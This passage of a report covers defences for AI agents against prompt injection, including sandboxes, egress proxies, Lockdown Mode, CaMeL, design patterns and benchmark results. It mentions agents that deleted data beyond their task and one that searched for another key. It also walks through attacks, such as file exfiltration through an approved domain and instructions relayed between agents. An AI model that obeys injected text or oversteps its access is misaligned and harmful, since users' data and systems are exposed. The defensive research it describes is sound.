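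In a separate comparison of nine models with the rules added, also giving the reviewers the agent's tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Anthropic withholds those outputs so that an attacker's text cannot influence the classifier. A company that shows its reviewer these outputs may catch more honest mistakes but make the reviewer easier to attack.

### Sandboxes, virtual machines and file rules

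A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Nobody has to judge each command, so it can act as a deterministic boundary.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system blocks commands from writing files outside the project folder. According to Anthropic, the same limits apply to any program that a command starts, including Terraform. By default, commands can read files elsewhere on the computer but have no network access. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that could do little harm.

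With the default permission to read, an agent could still find a key in a file outside the project, as the PocketOS agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. A company can prevent this by blocking access to particular locations.

The built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, Claude's file-editing tools and any MCP servers run outside it. A company can restrict those too by running the whole program inside a container or a virtual machine. Ordinary sandboxes share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. Where that risk is unacceptable, Anthropic recommends a separate virtual machine, which imitates a computer with its own kernel, or gVisor, which adds a layer of software between a container and the host's kernel.

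A program in a virtual machine can't access the user's files until somebody connects, or mounts, a folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. A read-only mount would have protected William Baude's lecture notes, but it would also have kept Claude from renumbering his pages. The no-delete mount would have allowed the renumbering, but an agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it.

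The software that enforces these rules has to follow any links before it checks a file's location. Otherwise a link inside a permitted folder could lead to files outside it, as 614 links did for the developer who lost 48,218 files.

Claude Code controls outgoing traffic from its sandbox by passing all of it through a proxy, a program that relays network requests and checks each destination against a list of approved domains. By default, the proxy checks the destination's name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot inspect what the agent sends. Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise its real destination. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

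### What the restrictions prevent and cost

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched safeguards on and off in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They planted harmful instructions in the material for ordinary programming jobs and ran 2,500 trials. All six agents used the same language model, GLM-5.2, so most of the differences between them came from the surrounding software. The table shows the shares of the attacker's aims and the user's requirements that the agents fulfilled. Each row comes from different tasks, so the rows are not comparable.

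| Safeguard | Attacker's aims, without it | Attacker's aims, with it | User's requirements, without it | User's requirements, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of risky actions | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
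| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The approver in the first row was a language model, so the result shows how well review can work when the reviewer doesn't get tired. With the same reviewer, attackers achieved 3.3% of their aims in Gemini CLI but 81.7% in Codex, possibly because the products differ in which actions they send for approval.

Network isolation stopped almost every attack it was tested against, but it also blocked much of the agent's legitimate work, nearly all of which depended on the network. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from the internet, and the planted attack used the same connection. Blocking that connection stopped both the attack and the installation.

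The average for the limit on file locations combines two very different results. The limit stopped every attack in Codex, where all of them had succeeded without it, but made no difference in Claude Code, where 97.5% succeeded either way. Settings that look the same can therefore have very different results in different products, so a company has to test the product it uses. The filter for injected instructions barely helped, though only one product allowed the comparison. It searched for known attack phrases, but the planted text read like ordinary steps in the job.

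The researchers also tried to determine which of ten security features each of 40 coding agents includes. In 69 of the 130 cases involving the 13 closed-source products, they could not tell from the available evidence whether the feature was present. Willison has similarly complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, and praised Anthropic's account of its own designs as an exception.

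### Three designs from one company

Anthropic contains the agent differently in each of its three main products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer with the operating system's sandbox. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

| Product | What the agent can reach | What the user must judge | What the design costs |
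|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container and any connected services | No individual commands | Start-up time, no lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | The project folder, other readable files and approved domains | Shell commands and new domains, unless auto mode reviews them | Little delay, but heavy reliance on the user's expertise |
| Cowork | The mounted folder, approved domains and any connected services | Which folder and services to connect | A full virtual machine to start, and less visibility for security software |

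The differences come from who uses each product. A programmer can usually tell that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. Anthropic did not think it fair to expect that of an office worker, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead of asking the user.

Claude Code's boundary is more flexible than that of the first version of Cowork, and therefore weaker. A program outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, so a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction can cause a command to run unrestricted. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception.

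In that version, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine, so that Claude can still respond and help fix the fault, but kept code execution inside. The company says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. For sensitive data, this change may matter more, because if a company connects Cowork to its database through a local server that can delete tables, the virtual machine does not stop the agent from deleting them. The protection then depends on which local servers administrators allow.

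### The leak through an approved domain

Cowork must contact Anthropic's API at `api.anthropic.com` to work, so that domain was on its approved list. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use the domain to steal files.

The attack began with a file in the user's mounted folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because `api.anthropic.com` was on its list of approved destinations.

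Every component worked as designed. The mistake was treating an approved domain as safe, when approval allows every action available there. Anthropic now describes a list of approved domains as a grant of capabilities. If the shop let its agent reach a cloud-storage service to fetch product photographs, an attacker might be able to make the agent upload the customer list to a different account on the same service.

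To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes only those requests to Anthropic's API that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic could not easily make the same check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

The repair covers only one domain. A company that approves ten domains has to check what each one allows, and check again whenever one of the services adds a feature. Anthropic observes that the widely used components in its designs, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. Zhu and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported failures of network isolation during their own security evaluations.

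### What security software can't inspect

Large companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack, such as a program suddenly reading thousands of files. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not look inside it.

Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine, which isolates Claude from the rest of the computer but also prevents monitoring software from inspecting what Claude does. Cowork appears to that software as a single process. If an agent inside the virtual machine deleted every file in the mounted folder, the security team might learn of it only from the user.

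Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. Logs are also useful only if somebody reads them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that removes most of ChatGPT's connections to outside systems. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it in February for businesses and other large organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

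ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode sets limits that hold whatever the model outputs. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request that could carry stolen text in the URL. It may not display images in ordinary replies, and it can't download files. OpenAI also turns off agent mode and deep research.

Approval prompts, filters and sandboxes apply to the last step of a data theft, when the data would leave the system. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that malicious instructions can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. An analyst who uploads a spreadsheet containing such instructions might keep the company's data private and still receive a false revenue figure.

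Connected apps are the main remaining route for data to leak. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it does not turn off every app, and administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an agent write anything an attacker could see, even through a trusted app. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, the OpenAI product most comparable to Claude Code.

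Willison thought the design looked "really good" because it targets the agent's ability to send data out, which is one part of the lethal trifecta. OpenAI has published no figures on how often data still escapes. Even without them, the mechanism is easier to assess than a classifier, because a disabled feature can't leak data. The apps an administrator leaves on need their own assessment.

### Data the agent is allowed to change

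Anthropic warns that an agent with any route to the network can still leak whatever it can read, and that one with a writable copy of a project can change it. No sandbox can remove this risk, because the user granted that access so the agent could do its job.

A sandbox that allowed changes only in a designated folder would probably have prevented three of the reported deletions: the profile folder lost during a backup, the 700 GB home directory and the 48,218 files behind the links. In each case, the agent deleted things outside the place where it had work to do.

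The same sandbox would have done little to protect DataTalks.Club, because Terraform needs a connection to Amazon Web Services to build anything there and sends delete commands over that same connection. Replit's agent needed access to the app's database to build the app, and at the time that database also held the live records. At PocketOS, a file boundary could have kept the agent from finding the token, but only if somebody had known the file contained one and blocked access to it.

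The shop could run its support agent in a virtual machine with no mounted folders and allow it to connect to only one network address, the shop's own PostgreSQL server. If the agent misread a ticket and sent `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'pending'`, the sandbox would allow the query because it was going to the approved address. Whether the orders were deleted would then depend on the privileges of the agent's login. If the agent instead looked up another customer's address and put it in a reply, the shop's own software would deliver the reply, because the agent is there to answer customers.

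## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

A sandbox limits where the shop's support agent can send a query, but the model that reads the customer's ticket still writes the query. Several research groups have tried to separate reading the ticket from writing the query, so that a ticket can supply facts without adding steps to the agent's work.

### One model to plan, another to read

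Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text or anything the quarantined model writes about it. Ordinary software stores each of the quarantined model's results under a name, such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the result without reading the result itself.

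An instruction hidden in an email can then mislead only a model that has no tools. Some designs also restrict what that model can pass back. In *L3M* (2026), a program asks a fresh model with no files or network access whether a web page that anyone could have edited reports a particular kind of bug. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A malicious page can still take over the model, but it can change only which of the three answers the program uses.

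Most jobs need more than a one-word answer from the quarantined model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person. Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025, in the paper that introduced their system, CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and explained the new design.

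### How CaMeL works

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
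4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with the people who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text also counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a policy for that tool. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

For the shop, the trusted request is its own standing instruction to find the order that a ticket concerns and answer the customer. The ticket itself is untrusted data. The planning model might write this:

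```python
ticket = get_ticket(8841)
number = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the order number in [ticket]", output_schema=int)
order = lookup_order(number)
reply = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Answer [ticket] using [order]", output_schema=str)
send_reply(recipient=ticket.sender, body=reply)
```

Suppose the ticket contains a fake note from the shop's technical staff asking for other customers' names and addresses. CaMeL fixed the program's steps before it opened the ticket, so the planning model never read the note and the program contains no query on the customers table. The quarantined model does read the note and may try to follow it, but it cannot query anything, so this attack fails.

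An attacker could leave the program's steps unchanged and write another customer's order number in the ticket. The program would then fetch that order, and the quarantined model would write its details into the reply. The order's label lists its owner as the only customer who may read it, and the reply inherits that restriction because it draws on the order. When the program reaches `send_reply`, the interpreter blocks the call because the recipient is not a permitted reader.

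That refusal happens only if someone has labelled the orders and written the policy. Tying `lookup_order` to the customer's logged-in session would block the same attack more simply. Because the shop's instruction is the same for every ticket, a programmer could also write the five steps once, without a planning model. CaMeL is more useful for an office assistant, whose user asks for something different each time.

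### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace and plants an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. It scores whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

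The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, which the team does not count among the attacks CaMeL should stop. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

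In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator and measured how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
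| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks on the models that were most vulnerable without it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling it immune, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in a large competition. The low attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may be due more to limited ability than to caution, since the model completed only 28% of the harmless tasks.

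In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much stronger a defence can look when it is tested only against fixed attacks. They had a language model rewrite the planted text repeatedly, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some of the defences that restrict an agent's actions still gave real protection. These results are the best argument for a design like CaMeL, because its fixed program does not depend on recognising hostile text, so better wording cannot add a step to it.

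Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so they tested the fixed program but not the check that would stop a reply containing a stranger's instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports results with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. A high security score may therefore come from a configuration that few people would want to use.

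### Instructions that pass between agents

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all the attacks that got past CaMeL passed through more than one agent. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent read the applicants' records from an SQL database, where an attacker had planted a request to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator then included the resulting summary in its message to a third agent, which handled notifications.

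The third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when one agent passed it to the next.

The proposed fix splits every message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of named values, which the receiving planner can use but not read. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

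### Six simpler patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six designs described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that after an agent reads untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
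|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
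| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted results only by name | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a call, unless a policy blocks it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words from the context once the model has turned them into a query | Influence the query itself |

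One of the paper's ten case studies is an agent that answers business questions from SQL databases. In the protected design, the model writes the query and the code that analyses the results but never reads the rows, so text planted in the database cannot reach it. The model also cannot look at an odd result and decide to run a second query, which is much of what an analyst does.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest limiting it to a fixed list of requests, or removing the customer's message before the model writes up the results.

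In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) gave each agent only the tools its task required, a restriction known as least privilege. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which tools each program can call. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel refused all 2,095 attempts to use a forbidden tool.

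Every attack that still succeeded used a tool the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had `send_money` so that it could pay a bill, and used it to pay the attacker instead. Limiting which tools an agent can use does not limit whom it pays, whereas a CaMeL policy can reject a recipient whose details came from an untrusted email. The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took each list of tools from the benchmark's solutions. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that attackers fool easily.

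### What a proof can guarantee

A benchmark cannot show that no attack will ever work. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to establish a narrower guarantee, based on comparing an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this sense if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not also learn from the twin.

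One of Dongol's theorems resembles the principle behind the six patterns. If the surrounding software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so by the first untrusted read, any plan is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the times at which the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance.

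Timing matters because if an agent reads an email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, it has already had a chance to send the secret. But a support agent that loses that ability before it reads a ticket cannot answer the customer. Dongol notes that software that refuses every call would pass the test perfectly, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

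A person's approval can restore a withdrawn tool if the approval covers the exact message to be sent. If a staff member approves only the next use of `send_reply`, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data, and the software will then block the reply the staff member meant to approve.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quicker test, partly inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

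- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means work that shares one context. An agent that needs all three properties must not operate without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

The support agent has all three properties. The email assistant in Meta's example avoids the problem by writing only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. That does not suit the shop, which has to answer every customer and sends too many replies to review. As with the trifecta, the shop's best option is to limit each session to one customer's records, which weakens property B.

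Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers changes to data as well as leaks. But Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that it wrongly treated combining A and C as safe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even if it sees nothing private. For example, if an agent tidies a public wiki, a planted instruction could make it delete pages. The rule would flag this agent only if the developer read "sensitive system" broadly enough to include the wiki.

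The rule also does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, as Meta acknowledges. At DataTalks.Club, Claude worked from Grigorev's requests and his own files, so it could access and change sensitive systems but did not process untrusted input. This satisfied the rule, but Claude still deleted the course platform.

A team of agents can break the rule even when each member obeys it. Alhindi built a team of five that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, and others check invoices, approve payments and send the money. No agent has all three properties, but they pass text to one another. In 23 of 40 runs, an instruction hidden in an email reached the coordinator, and in seven of those the coordinator changed a supplier's bank account details. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a conventional program that extracts four fields from each invoice.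 In 40 more runs, the instruction reached no agent and no details changed.

### False information in a legitimate decision

An attacker does not always need to give the agent a command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, list four conditions that an agent must meet for its actions to reflect what the user wanted:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
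- Data-flow integrity: data goes only where its origin allows.
- Judgment integrity: hostile text does not distort the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description promises.

They say CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data-flow integrity but does nothing for judgment or tool integrity. "Fully" overstates the protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence from untrusted text. If a program sets a value only when that text meets some condition, the value may keep a trusted label.

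The gap in judgment matters more to the shop. Suppose its agent also handles refunds, and its program uses the quarantined model to decide whether a ticket qualifies, then issues a refund if the answer is yes. An attacker can't add a step to the program by writing "refund $500 and close the case" in a ticket, but can write a ticket that gets the model to answer yes. The interpreter then pays the customer who sent the ticket, following a branch the planner wrote and using a tool the planner chose.

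Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity with an equation. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent must read, and δ some added text that does not change the right answer. If J is the agent's decision, then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the text added. A paragraph about how loyal the customer has been should not alter the decision on a refund. The researchers know of no technique that guarantees this. A system can keep untrusted text away from the choice of tools, but it cannot keep a ticket away from a decision about that ticket.

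A plain lie is even harder to guard against. If a customer falsely writes that a vase arrived broken, the claim is relevant, and a fair reader might believe it. The equation does not rule this out, because the lie changes what a sensible reader would conclude from the ticket. The planted documents that made two commercial data agents report false figures worked similarly.

Shops already deal with dishonest customers who write to human staff. They ask for photographs, check the carrier's records and cap the refunds a junior employee can approve. The same measures would help here because they base the decision on evidence the customer did not write, or limit the cost of a wrong decision.

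### Checking each action outside the model

A company can enforce some rules without redesigning the agent. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs an agent and decides whether to allow each tool call, deny it or ask a person. The software first denies anything on a list of unsafe operations. It then applies any read-only restriction, the rules for that run, the company's rules and the defaults for the current mode. The model can propose a call but cannot reorder or skip these checks.

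In one of the paper's examples, a support desk agent can look up a customer, search the help pages and draft a reply without permission, because none of these affects anyone outside the company. Sending the reply needs a separate decision. In the sample policy, Agentao allows it if the call's "confidence" value is at least 0.9, and otherwise denies it.

That policy runs outside the model, but one of its inputs is a confidence value that the model supplies, so a ticket that misleads the model could also lead it to write 0.95. A sounder policy would use facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the order belongs to the person who will receive the reply.

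Agentao also records each decision and tool call. After a failure, these records help a company work out what happened. Jin and colleagues say Agentao offers no formal guarantee of safety, and they did not measure how often it stops harmful actions or interferes with useful ones.

### What these designs cost

An agent cannot complete some tasks if it has to commit to a plan too early. On AssetOpsBench, a test based on managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which suggests that better planners need to revise their plans less often. Most failures occurred when a tool's result showed that another step was needed. For example, if a customer's ticket turned out to concern two parcels, a program written for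 one could not look up the other.

Other tasks are hard to secure because the user wants outside text to choose the action. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required instead of naming an action. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a test in which CaMeL, with its policies off, was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of its tools, which recreated an ordinary, vulnerable agent inside the protected program.

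Someone also has to write and update the policies. Each new tool needs its own policy, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical for agents that use large collections of third-party tools. When no policy settles a case, CaMeL can ask the user, but people may approve such prompts without reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon Web Services, and he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such rules.

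*ToolFence* (2026) attributes the extra computation to writing the program, running it in the restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model each time text has to be interpreted. A company can offset part of this by using a smaller quarantined model. If that model runs on the company's own machines, the provider of the planning model never sees the private data.

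Developers must also describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to handle results it will not see. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a stricter language designed for security, because some of Python's flexible features make programs hard to check automatically. Python is convenient for CaMeL, though, because every current model already writes it well.

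### When the request is honest and the agent misreads it

Labels record where a value came from, not whether the plan makes sense. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the agent to clear out the test orders, and the planning model wrongly treats orders marked "pending" as test orders. The request is genuine, the program contains no outside text and every value has a trusted label. Unless a policy restricts deletions themselves, the interpreter will delete the pending orders. Dongol's proofs do not cover this failure either, because they do not address whether the planner interpreted the request correctly.

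A fixed program can even carry a mistake further than an ordinary agent would. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The coordinator's program, written before the answer arrived, used the substitute. An ordinary agent could have noticed the mismatch. If the program's next step had been to update or delete records, it could have changed the wrong ones.

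One advantage of fixed programs here is that they leave less room to improvise. A program written only to work on PocketOS's test system would have stopped at the credential mismatch instead of looking for another key. However, CaMeL can have its planner write a new program after an error, and that program could include a search for keys if the agent had a tool for reading files. A person can also read a short program before it runs, although reading the command beforehand did not save Grigorev's course platform.

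### From prototypes to products

The results above come from benchmarks and prototypes. Alhindi's system ran on emulated hardware, in a configuration that seL4's mathematical proofs do not cover. The agents in Meta's article are hypothetical, and the cases in *Agentao* are illustrations. None of this work gives a failure rate for a company's live database.

Some widely used products include parts of this approach. Claude Code's auto mode keeps tool results away from its classifier, much as CaMeL keeps them away from its planner. But the agent it reviews still reads those results, so planted text can determine which action the agent proposes. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode controls egress, which limits property C in Meta's rule.

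Advice to companies is also moving towards checking individual actions. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. The shop's database login does not show which customer the agent is acting for, so the software between the model and the database has to keep track of who wrote the ticket.
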